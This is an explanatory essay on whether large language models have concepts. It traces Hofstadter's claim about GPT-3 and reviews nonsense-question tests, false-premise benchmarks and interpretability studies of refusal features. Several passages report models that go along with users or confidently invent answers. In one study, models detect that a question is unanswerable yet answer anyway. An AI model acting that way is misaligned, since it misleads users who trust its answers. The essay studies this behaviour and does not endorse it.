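# Do large language models have concepts, or do they only draw on absorbed text?

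## The claim that GPT-3 had no concepts, and how language models work

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a vast amount of writing to predict how a text continues. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could write fluent prose for several paragraphs, and models of the same general kind now run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People have argued from the start about what, if anything, lies behind the prose. Part of that argument is over whether an LLM has anything like concepts or only draws on what people have already written. Somebody who has the concept of a bridge can explain what bridges are for, recognise one in an unfamiliar shape, and notice the mistake in a question that assumes bridges eat.

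In June 2022, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, concluded in *The Economist* that "There are no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes." He wrote that the system instead drew its answers from an "unimaginably huge amount of absorbed text." He and a colleague, David Bender, had been asking GPT-3 silly questions, such as what fried eggs eat for breakfast, and it had given a confident answer to each of the ones he printed. Hofstadter had no objection in principle to a thinking machine, since he had maintained for decades that minds emerge from trillions of tiny computational processes. *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (Sejnowski, 2022) reprints his essay along with a neuroscientist's reply.

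### Two claims, and a separate question about consciousness

That conclusion makes two claims, that GPT-3 had no concepts and that its output came from absorbed text. The second could easily be true and the first false. Hofstadter joined them with the word "rather", as if having concepts and drawing on absorbed text were rival explanations of the same answers, and proving the second claim would prove the first.

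Hofstadter told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that in the mid-1960s he wrote a program that made up sentences by taking a random path through a network of grammar and filling the slots with random words. Some of the sentences sounded fairly meaningful, but there was no meaning behind the words. The program had only grammar and vocabulary, with no store of prose to draw on, so a system can hold almost no text and still lack concepts. Conversely, an actor can know all of *Hamlet* by heart and also have a concept of a ghost. How much text GPT-3 copied therefore doesn't show whether it had concepts.

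The phrase "draws on absorbed text" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that GPT-3 got everything it had from text. That is true, but it doesn't rule out concepts, since most people got their concept of the Andromeda galaxy from books and pictures. Or it may mean that the text is somehow still in the system, which looks things up in it. Only this second reading offers an alternative to concepts. Hofstadter seems to have meant something close to it. He wrote of GPT-3 "adroitly drawing on its vast database", and he said it babbled about dropping things onto Andromeda because it had absorbed no text on the subject.

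The lookup reading is also the one his critics attacked. Sejnowski replied that such networks train on far more text than their weights could memorise, so they have to form a condensed internal representation of it, which lets them respond to new questions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who had written for the same magazine about LaMDA, Google's own LLM, made a similar argument. He pointed out that LaMDA's 137 billion learned numbers would fit on a laptop, and that it completed the phrase "a wing is for producing" with "lift", even though a web search for the phrase had found nothing. These are decent arguments against wholesale copying, although one missing phrase is not much evidence and the storage argument is harder to answer. They don't address the negative claim that GPT-3 had no concepts, because a condensed representation of text might represent only which words tend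 to occur together.

Hofstadter's essay was about consciousness, but neither of these claims is. He was answering people who thought that neural networks were close to being conscious, and he offered GPT-3's hollowness as a reason for doubt. On his own account, though, a system could have concepts without being conscious. Near the end of the essay he allowed that a network combined with sight, hearing and physical action might eventually form "genuinely flexible concepts" and recognise absurd questions as absurd, but he added that this still would not amount to consciousness. The system would also have to know itself as well as people know themselves. He calls this condition a "strange loop" and thought it was at least decades away.

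He called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. Although this sounds like a complaint about self-knowledge, he listed the recognition of absurd inputs together with flexible concepts. That grouping seems right, because a person mainly needs to understand what eggs are to reject the breakfast question.

### How a language model works

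An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Murray Shanahan, who works on AI and its philosophy at Imperial College London, uses the prompt "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" as an example in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Given this prompt, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. In symbols, given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the model computes P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). A small program around the model then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After a couple of rounds, the program will probably have added "the Shire".

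The probabilities come from training. The weights, which are the numbers that govern the model's calculations, start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program takes a stretch of real text, has the model predict each token from the tokens before it, and computes a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave "Shire" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7, and if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the process with more text. This procedure is called gradient descent. After training, the weights stay fixed. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and they contain whatever it learned.

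The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the weights to compute a new list for every token from the current lists for that token and the earlier tokens, so the list for "returned" can come to carry information about Frodo. These lists are called activations. Unlike the weights, they depend on the text the model is processing.

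The difference between weights and activations matters for Hofstadter's claim. Any passages of text that GPT-3 stored were in its weights, but if it was using something like a concept of a bridge, that concept should appear in its activations, as a pattern that occurs when the text is about bridges and that affects the output.

This alone does not make a chatbot. Shanahan points out that a question followed directly by its answer is not an especially likely stretch of text. Developers can get around this by putting a hidden passage before the user's words, written like a play script with a clever and knowledgeable machine as one of the characters, and letting the model continue the script. They also train the model further on examples of good answers and on human raters' preferences. Training on these ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

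Shanahan argues that this later training changes little, since the result is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, slightly skewed towards what the raters like. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that a model only predicts likely tokens after its first training, but thinks this description stops being true after the later training. The commenter's view seems stronger, because although the model still outputs probabilities, they are no longer estimates of how existing human text would continue. Shanahan's description could still fit an imagined larger body of text, with enough extra examples of what the raters approve of, but the model's developers never had that text to train on. "Absorbed text" therefore accounts for only part of the behaviour of models later than GPT-3.

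### What the training objective leaves open

"Predicts the next token" describes a language model's output and how the training program scores it. It doesn't specify what happens between input and output, so it doesn't rule out concepts in the model.

Noema's *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind* illustrates this with a chess program that receives a string of characters encoding a position and returns "yes" or "no" according to whether Black can capture anything. Anybody writing such a program would have it work out where the pieces stand and then apply the rules of chess, because the alternative, a table with an entry for every possible position, would be far too large. Someone who knew only that the program turns strings into strings could not tell whether it represented the board internally or looked up the answer in a table.

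Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the penalty. That could be a table of common phrases, a rule of thumb about which words go together, or a procedure that works out the situation the text describes, and it may well differ by topic. Shanahan notes that since neural networks can approximate any computable function, training might discover mechanisms that deserve a description in higher-level terms, if those mechanisms are the best way to predict. He doubts that "belief" would be the right term for them, because the model lacks contact with the world, but he does not rule out that they exist.

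Inferring from a few good answers that a model has concepts is just as hasty. Agüera y Arcas told LaMDA a story in which a girl called Lucy gives a boy a dandelion, the boy squashes it, and a second boy looks satisfied. LaMDA gave sensible answers about what the children might be feeling, and he concluded that predicting human dialogue forces a model to learn how to model people. He may be right, but the training objective rewards a good prediction however the network arrives at it, and a network could produce a few good answers about one story in more than one way. Finding out which way a given model uses requires varying the questions systematically or looking at the activations.

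### Parrots, encyclopedias and the word "belief"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the best-known description of this sort fifteen months before Hofstadter's essay. Much of the paper is about harms such as bias and deliberate misuse, but it also defines a language model as a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means that chance plays a part). This is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by statistics about how the forms combine and without any reference to meaning.

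Bender, Gebru and colleagues say that a language model stitches text together and lacks meaning, much as the earlier claim said that GPT-3 draws on absorbed text and lacks concepts. Their argument is different and starts from the training data. They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the model gets only the forms, so it has no access to the meanings. They add that people who talk to each other have intentions and keep track of each other's minds, while nothing in the training data involved sharing thoughts with a listener. They conclude that readers supply the coherence of the model's text themselves.

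Hofstadter argues from GPT-3's bad answers, so a later model that answers every silly question sensibly would count against his position. It would not count against Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who already allowed that a large model might handle form well enough to pass tests of understanding without understanding. Their position is therefore harder to refute, but also less informative about any particular model. However, they make a more testable claim when they write that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Neither the training objective nor the make-up of the training data settles whether a network has built a model of some part of the world, but researchers can investigate this by looking inside the network.

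The phrase has since drawn criticism. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on chatbots that discuss their own supposed sentience, calls current models "surely more than" stochastic parrots. Salvaggio's *🎯🦜* (October 2026) describes the analogy as increasingly contested and notes that Bender and another of its authors, Margaret Mitchell, both wrote updates that year.

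Shanahan cites the parrots paper with approval but disagrees with its positive claim. He writes that an LLM could not solve reasoning problems that are new to it if it only cut and pasted fragments of its training text, and that it does not work that way. In his toy example, a prompt shows that "brink, brank" leads to "brunk" and that "spliffy, splaffy" leads to "spluffy", and then offers "crick, crack". The most likely continuation is "cruck", which the model can produce even if nobody has written that sequence before. But the model hardly needs a concept of anything to swap a vowel. Quite a lot of what LLMs do may likewise be neither copying nor understanding, which is one more reason not to treat the two halves of Hofstadter's sentence as the only options.

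Shanahan denies that a bare LLM, a model with no surrounding system, knows or believes anything. A model may give a high probability to "Burundi" after the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is". Shanahan says that knowing one word tends to follow others is different from knowing where Burundi is. For example, a person can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. An encyclopedia contains the fact about Burundi without believing it, and so does the model. On this view, belief requires the ability to check what one says against the world and revise it.

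This is a claim about belief, and Shanahan says explicitly that he takes no position on meaning. He does deny that the model has the concepts of truth and falsehood, because it has no means of using them in anything like the way people do. By this reasoning, having a concept depends on what one can do with it, not on how much text one has stored.

Many readers nevertheless took Shanahan to be saying that an LLM is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. Shanahan (2024) rejected that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explaining that his point was about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". The word fits where somebody can go over to a pot, look in, and report whether it is full, which a simple text-only chatbot cannot do. It needs fewer caveats as systems acquire vision, the ability to fetch web pages and run code, and perhaps a body.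 This argument does not support the claim that LLMs have no concepts, since it is compatible with their having concepts or lacking them.

### What Hofstadter said later

By June 2023, when Kim interviewed him, Hofstadter's view had changed a lot. He described the view that everything ChatGPT produces is inherently meaningless as "misleading and misled". The words in his old sentence program had no meaning, he said, because they were not tracking anything. He thought symbols gain meaning when they correspond to things in the world systematically, coherently and over a long time, and today's systems seemed to him to be doing that "a great deal". He acknowledged that they still failed at times, and mentioned a ChatGPT "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (for n = 1, it is 4). But he felt that he had to start assigning meaning to their symbols, and that meaning implied ideas, ideas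 implied thinking, and thinking implied some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew how far down it we were.

The step from meaning to ideas bears directly on concepts. Hofstadter said "ideas", and he was talking about ChatGPT and its successors, so strictly speaking he did not take back his sentence about GPT-3. Still, it is hard to see how a system could have ideas without concepts. The last step, to consciousness, is a separate matter, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2022 essay, where flexible concepts were not enough for consciousness. One can accept the earlier steps without accepting this one.

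The more famous parts of the interview have less to do with concepts. Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that the prospect of machines eclipsing humanity terrified him. He was reacting to the speed of progress in chess, Go, translation and conversation. He also said that with the newer systems "it feels like there is something more there that merits the word I", which is about selfhood. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the 2022 sentence with the interview and concluded that his views had changed. His views on concepts did change, but the evidence for this is the passage about meaning, and the post quotes only his remarks about being terrified.

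A month later Hofstadter wrote about GPT-4 in *The Atlantic*. A reader had sent him a text in which GPT-4, writing as Hofstadter, explained why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. According to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), he called the result a travesty and dismissed the idea that machines could validly replace human authors as an illusion. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023), a page of reading notes, quotes him as "profoundly troubled" by models that are "inundating the world with fakery". His complaint is about truth and authorship, not concepts, since a model could invent false motives for him whether or not it had concepts.

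In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a letter from Hofstadter to someone who believed that LLMs were becoming conscious. The passages this person had sent read to Hofstadter like regurgitated science fiction about conscious robots, glib and empty, with nothing that resembled genuine thinking. He wrote that people forget how much text LLMs have absorbed.

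So the absorbed text is back, but with a smaller job. In 2022 it was supposed to explain all of GPT-3's answers. In the letter it explains why models sound convincing on one subject, a subject on which there are thousands of stories to imitate. The letter is mostly about selfhood: being an "I", Hofstadter says, is a matter of suffering, joy, curiosity and the fear of death, along with experience of the physical world. His denial of genuine thinking does pull against what he told Kim. But he was judging a batch of excited emails by their style, and a system can write empty prose about its own awakening and have a serviceable concept of a river. (Plenty of people manage both.)

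Hofstadter appears to have published nothing further on the question in 2026, though others have continued to discuss his views. In September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson addressed the idea, which many readers took from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that self-reference would be the secret of intelligence. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that AIs now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that nobody had to build self-reference into them. The models learned to talk about themselves through the same training that taught them to talk about Pokémon or plate tectonics. Aaronson leaves open the possibility that strange loops have something to do with consciousness. He is criticizing a theory of how to produce intelligence, and he takes the models' conversational competence as given, without asking whether concepts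 produce it.

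## Testing models with nonsense questions

Hofstadter's evidence for his claim about GPT-3 was a list of nine questions and answers, which Sejnowski reprints in full. He and David Bender asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and GPT-3 gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge crossed Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 gave October 2016. When they asked instead about Egypt crossing the bridge, it gave October 13, 2017. Other answers were that a violin breaks into four parts if a jelly bean lands on it, and that the number of President Obama's friends isn't prime, since Obama himself isn't a prime number.

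Spelled out, the argument from these answers goes like this:

1. GPT-3 answered absurd questions as if they were sensible.
2. Anything that grasped what bridges and countries are would have noticed the absurdity.
3. Anything that noticed the absurdity would have objected.
4. So GPT-3 did not grasp what bridges and countries are.
5. So it had no concepts.

The weakest premise is that anything that noticed a question was nonsense would have objected to it. A student who meets a baffling exam question usually writes something anyway, assuming the teacher wants an answer. GPT-3 was in a similar position because it had learned to continue texts plausibly, and in most texts a question about a world record is followed by an answer that gives the record.

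People also fail to notice absurdities in things they understand. Ask how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, and many people who know perfectly well that it was Noah will answer "two". Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It works because Moses and Noah are so alike, though, and hardly anybody would fall for a bridge crossing Egypt, so this excuse only goes so far. (It goes further for the Channel question, since a Sudanese refugee walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in 2015.)

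Even if GPT-3 had no idea what a bridge is, it wouldn't follow that it had no concepts. The economist Gary Smith made the same faulty inference a few months before Hofstadter. He asked GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed, and it answered that there was nothing to worry about. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) quotes his conclusion that such programs "literally do not know what any of the words in the question mean". Smith's question is better than Hofstadter's in that it makes sense and has a correct answer, so nobody can say that GPT-3 was playing along with nonsense. But a person can be badly wrong about the safety of stairs and still know what stairs are, so the wrong answer doesn't show that GPT-3 didn't know what the words meant.

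GPT-3's results were more mixed on a larger set of everyday questions. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) gave the model the openings of 80 short stories and graded its continuations. When a story put bleach into a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 had the drinker taste it and spit it out. When the story put in suntan lotion instead, GPT-3 wrote that the juice tasted the same as before. On a strict grading, it succeeded 40 times, failed 32 times and gave 8 flawed answers, so either juice example alone would give a misleading impression of its performance.

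### Asking again with a warning

Sejnowski repeated two of Hofstadter's questions. His prompt introduced GPT-3 as a highly intelligent question-answering bot, and he first asked a sensible question about where the 1992 Olympics took place. GPT-3 correctly answered Barcelona, but then gave 10 hours and 33 minutes as the record for walking across the Channel and said that the bridge had crossed Egypt in 1978. Next, he added to the prompt that the bot replies "Nonsense" to nonsense. GPT-3 again answered Barcelona, and it answered "Nonsense" to the other two questions.

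In Sejnowski's unwarned run, GPT-3 gave a different record and date from the ones Hofstadter got, so it was evidently filling in a time and a date where the text needed them, rather than looking up a stored false fact about the bridge. The run also counts against a popular excuse for GPT-3, that Hofstadter's string of silly questions had locked it into giving silly answers. Sejnowski asked the Channel question straight after a sensible one, and GPT-3 still made up a record.

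Sejnowski concluded that GPT-3 is not clueless if the prompt is right, and that Hofstadter's result might reflect his prompting more than the model. Two questions are weak evidence for this. When Sejnowski also asked for explanations, the results were mixed. GPT-3 explained that asking how many angels fit on a pin wrongly presupposes that angels take up space. This is a good answer, but people have written about those angels for centuries, so GPT-3 may have drawn on absorbed text. It also classed "How tall is an ant?" as nonsense, because ants come in different sizes. This was partly due to the prompt, which told it to treat questions with "no clear answer" as nonsense too, but a person with the same instructions would probably have said "a few millimetres".

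A LessWrong user called rictic ran a similar test with a prompt that told GPT-3 to answer real questions and reply "yo be real" to nonsense. Rictic flipped a coin before each question to decide whether to ask a real or a silly one, and reported that GPT-3 could tell them apart. Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had run the story test with Marcus, thought GPT-3 might instead be separating ordinary questions from unusual ones (Davis, 2022). If so, it would also reply "yo be real" to questions that were odd but meaningful.

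To find out, he wrote roughly two dozen questions, most of them meaningful but unusual. He also thought the prompt was unfair, because "yo be real" is a natural reply to a question that nobody could be expected to answer. So he gave GPT-3 three options: answer the question if it knew the answer, say "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but it didn't, and say "yo be real" if the question was pure nonsense. He included one example of each, using Hofstadter's question about how many pieces of sound there are in a cloud as the example of nonsense.

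GPT-3 used "yo be real" four times. One of these was for the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster, which is fair enough. The other three were for meaningful questions, among them whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It answered "I don't know" to many more, including some very easy ones, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It ventured a real answer seven times and was right five times. (It correctly expected a solar eclipse in Buffalo on April 8, 2024, and then expected one on April 7 as well.)

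Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at sorting the three kinds of question but was "certainly not reliable", and he noted that the sample was very small. His suspicion was partly right, because GPT-3 did sometimes mistake unusual questions for nonsense. But it put most of the unusual questions under "I don't know", which was correct for some of them, such as whether Lady Gaga's lawyer owns a Schnauzer.

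Davis also tried some of his questions with rictic's original prompt, which did not suggest "I don't know" as a reply. GPT-3 then gave wrong answers to the same questions where it had previously said it didn't know. So whether it made up an answer depended a good deal on which replies the prompt suggested.

### How much the warning gives away

One reader of rictic's post defended Hofstadter with an argument about base rates. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so without a warning a model should treat any given question as almost certainly sensible. A warning removes most of that certainty before the question appears, so spotting nonsense becomes much easier and much less impressive.

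Bayes' theorem shows how much easier. For a piece of evidence E, such as an odd combination of words,

P(nonsense | E) / P(sense | E) = [P(nonsense) / P(sense)] × [P(E | nonsense) / P(E | sense)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence appears in nonsense questions than in sensible ones. Suppose the model should object once it is 80% confident that a question is nonsense, which means odds of 4 to 1. If a warning has raised the starting probability to 1/3, the starting odds are 1 to 2, and a likelihood ratio of 8 is enough. If the starting probability is 1/10,000, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, and the ratio has to be about 40,000.

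A program could reach a ratio of 8 without understanding anything, by noticing that "Obama" and "prime number" seldom appear in the same sentence, that "transport" seldom takes "Egypt" as its object, and so on. If each clue is twice as common in nonsense as in sense, and the clues are independent, three are enough for a ratio of 8. A ratio of 40,000 would take sixteen. Someone who knows what a bridge is doesn't need sixteen clues, because they can tell that what the question describes is impossible.

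In Davis's test, GPT-3 said "yo be real" to about one in eight of the meaningful questions, so even if it had caught every piece of nonsense, its ratio on questions like these would have been only about 8. Davis deliberately chose odd questions, and GPT-3 would surely have raised fewer false alarms on ordinary ones. But his test gives no reason to think its ratio was anywhere near 40,000.

So the base-rate argument does take much of the shine off the warned tests. It doesn't rescue Hofstadter's conclusion, though, because whether a model objects depends on two things:

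P(objection) ≈ P(nonsense | question) × P(objection | nonsense).

The base-rate argument is about the first factor, how confident the model is that the question is nonsense. The second factor is how likely the answerer in this text is to object to nonsense, which may be very unlikely for a bot built to answer questions. GPT-3 could have been almost certain that the bridge question was absurd and still have produced a date. Sejnowski's extra sentence raised both factors, so his comparison can't show which one changed the answers. Hofstadter's test can't separate them either, because either factor could make the product low.

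The figure of 1/10,000 was also only a guess. It may be about right for questions about bridges crossing Egypt, but people often ask questions that contain mistakes. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false assumption. Correcting the asker is normal on such forums, and models train on a lot of text of this kind.

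### Newer tests of nonsense and false premises

By 2026 there was a benchmark of questions like Hofstadter's. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench puts 100 nonsense questions to each model, from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. The nonsense is much harder to spot than in Hofstadter's question about fried eggs and breakfast. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes a question that asks how much of the change in a company's quarterly profits is due to the font weight of its invoices and how much to the colours of its financial dashboards. Three models grade each response as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense, and one of the graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also takes the test. The prompts don't warn the models that the questions may be nonsense, so the results are more comparable to Hofstadter's than to Sejnowski's.

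In figures that Gostev published with Arena, a site that ranks AI models, the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both reached 48%. All of these models have since had successors. Larger models did not always do better, as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78% while DeepSeek V3.2, which is larger, reached 13%. Letting a model reason at length before answering did not reliably help, and in several model families it reduced pushback. Gostev suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they are given, without checking whether it is worth solving.

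These scores are hard to read as a measure of which models have concepts. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91%, and The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* dates the change in the Claude models to the end of 2025. The improvement presumably did not come from learning basic concepts, such as what an invoice is. Gostev's explanation is that developers can train models to push back, and that Anthropic did so. If that is right, the older models failed largely because they tended to go along with the user, which is the second factor again.

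The scoring has a similar problem. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, argues that it confuses detecting nonsense with a style of response, since the top marks go to models that flatly refuse to engage. According to petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, Gostev's repository for the project, GPT-5.5 chat pushed back clearly on 34 questions, raised some objection but carried on with 39, and accepted 27 as if they made sense. By the official measure, it caught about a third of the nonsense. But it noticed something wrong in nearly three quarters of the questions, and that is the figure that matters for the argument about concepts.

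A more basic weakness is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a program that replied "that makes no sense" to everything would get full marks. Including sensible questions as well, as rictic and Davis both did, fixes this.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tests a small language model that runs on the user's own device. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about the properties of things that don't exist, the model invented an answer 69.1% of the time and held back 30.9% of the time. On 150 answerable questions, it wrongly held back once (0.7%). Holding back is therefore evidence of a false premise, with a likelihood ratio of about 44, although that figure rests on a single false alarm and could easily be much higher or lower. The paper attributes the invented answers to a failure to recognise when a question should not be answered, but the controls don't establish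 this, because a model that recognised the problem and answered anyway would produce the same numbers.

False alarms also do harm in practice. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that a weak check for false assumptions makes a model worse at answering questions in general. A refusal may also have nothing to do with the false premise. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave models false-premise questions along with increasing amounts of text. Claude Haiku refused none of the questions with about 2,000 tokens of text and 90% of them with 128,000. It had mostly stopped answering and was hardly better at spotting mistakes, so a test that counted every refusal as a success would have wrongly shown a large improvement.

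The models did badly on the Reddit questions, whose false assumptions are ones that real people hold. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* measured how well a model's confidence in its answer separates 500 sound questions from 500 with a false assumption. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty question looks more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Across five models, confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.58. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound, which is about as explicit as a warning can be, helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B rated the soundness of sound questions at 0.93 on average and that of faulty ones at 0.84. The mistakes in these questions are subtler than those in Hofstadter's, however, and many of the people who asked the questions had concepts of the things they were wrong about.

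### Whether a model registers that it does not know

When Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", he was also claiming that it could not tell when it had no idea. Sensible questions can test this too, if they are hard enough. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and allows them to decline. It then takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better.

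A model's accuracy and its guessing rate are quite separate. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and guessed on 81% of the rest, so about half of all its responses were wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but guessed on only 26% of the rest, so about a fifth of its responses were wrong answers. The guessing rate can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had dropped from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. On the firm's current list, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%.

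A model could bring its guessing rate down to zero by declining every question, so a low rate alone doesn't prove that it can tell which questions it can answer. Giving many correct answers while seldom guessing is stronger evidence, because the model then needs something inside it that differs between the questions it can answer and the ones it can't.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found something of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. A feature is a pattern of activation that responds to one recognisable thing.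 For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names on which it was active from the share of known names on which it was active, and looked for features where this difference was large for all four types of name.

The best features were surprisingly general. One responded to LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown, the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

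These features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues boosted the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the smallest Gemma model, it refused almost all of 100 questions, and it also refused to answer about a famous player. When they boosted the known-name feature, it made up facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The unknown-name feature seems to work partly by interfering with attention, the step in which the model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so less information about the name reaches the answer. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The researchers found the features with an autoencoder trained on the base model, which has had no chat training, so the model had this signal before anyone taught it to admit ignorance.

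In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used a method called attribution graphs to trace a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a chat, features that lead to "I can't answer" are on by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that switch them off, while an invented name, Michael Batkin, leaves them on. The mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but the model couldn't name one of his papers and gave a famous paper by other people instead. To get clear effects, the researchers had to set the features far beyond their normal range, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

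Ferrando and colleagues say this may be a form of self-knowledge, but "a sense of familiarity" might be a better description, since the model may recognise a name without knowing much about it. When they asked the smallest Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it tended to answer "yes" even for names it didn't know. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the model uses the same known-name features across languages, and that boosting or suppressing them worked even where the model was wrong. In Arabic, for example, it confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

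Even so, "no idea that it has no idea" is too strong a description of models like these, at least for names. Whether GPT-3 had such a signal is unknown, but it probably wouldn't have helped with Hofstadter's questions. The Golden Gate Bridge and Egypt are both famous, so a mechanism that switches off the refusal whenever a name is familiar would, if anything, make the model more likely to answer. The question is absurd because of how it combines the two, and noticing that takes some grasp of how large bridges and countries are.

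Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for a signal about the question as a whole. They gave 11 models unanswerable questions in mathematics and programming, along with closely matched answerable ones. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined because computing it means dividing by zero, but a model may answer 0. Before the models began to answer, a single direction in their activations separated the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones with a score of 0.94, on the same scale where 0.5 is chance.

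So the models often answered even though they had detected that something was wrong. Du and Hu compared the impossibility direction with the one that leads models to refuse harmful requests and found the two almost unrelated. In four of the models, pushing the activations along the impossibility direction made the model more likely to treat a question as invalid, and pushing them the other way made it less likely to, though this worked better in some models than in others. They conclude that the models recognize the problem but fail to turn that recognition into a refusal. The premise that anything that noticed the absurdity would have objected is therefore false for these questions.

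That result covers mathematics and code, where strict rules determine what is impossible, and Du and Hu don't extend it to false premises about the world. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar gap. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, could tell answerable from unanswerable questions in Llama 3.1 8B with 97.4% accuracy, but the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. However, a probe can pick up on how the questions were written. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found near-perfect separation on a popular set of unanswerable questions, but most of it was specific to that set. The usable signal was only about 0.7 on the Reddit questions, which involve laypeople's mistakes about the world and so are much closer to the question about a bridge crossing Egypt than a question about a cotangent is.

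## What it takes to have a concept

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it takes to have a concept, such as that of a bridge or a country. They have several theories, and a machine could have the concept of a bridge according to one but not another.

Most theorists agree that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts. The thought that bridges are expensive, for example, contains the concept of a bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) explains that some philosophers take these building blocks to be mental representations, while others take them to be abilities. Still others identify them with meanings, which they regard as abstract objects that would exist even if nobody thought of them. Cognitive scientists now typically treat concepts as representations, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A representation is an internal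 state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. In an LLM, it would be a pattern of activation.

### Definitions, prototypes and theories

The oldest theory is that a concept is a definition. The concept of a bachelor consists of the simpler concepts UNMARRIED and MAN, and somebody is a bachelor if and only if he is both. A simple program could label everyone listed in a database as unmarried and male a bachelor. But to have the concept of a bachelor, the program would also need the two simpler concepts, and having database columns with those headings isn't enough. So the theory mostly replaces the question of whether a machine has a concept with the question of whether it has the simpler ones.

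The view that having a concept means knowing its definition also fits people poorly, because hardly any words have a definition that everyone accepts. Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and after dozens of papers philosophers still haven't agreed on a replacement. People may have a definition of knowledge that they can't put into words, but it is equally possible that they have none.

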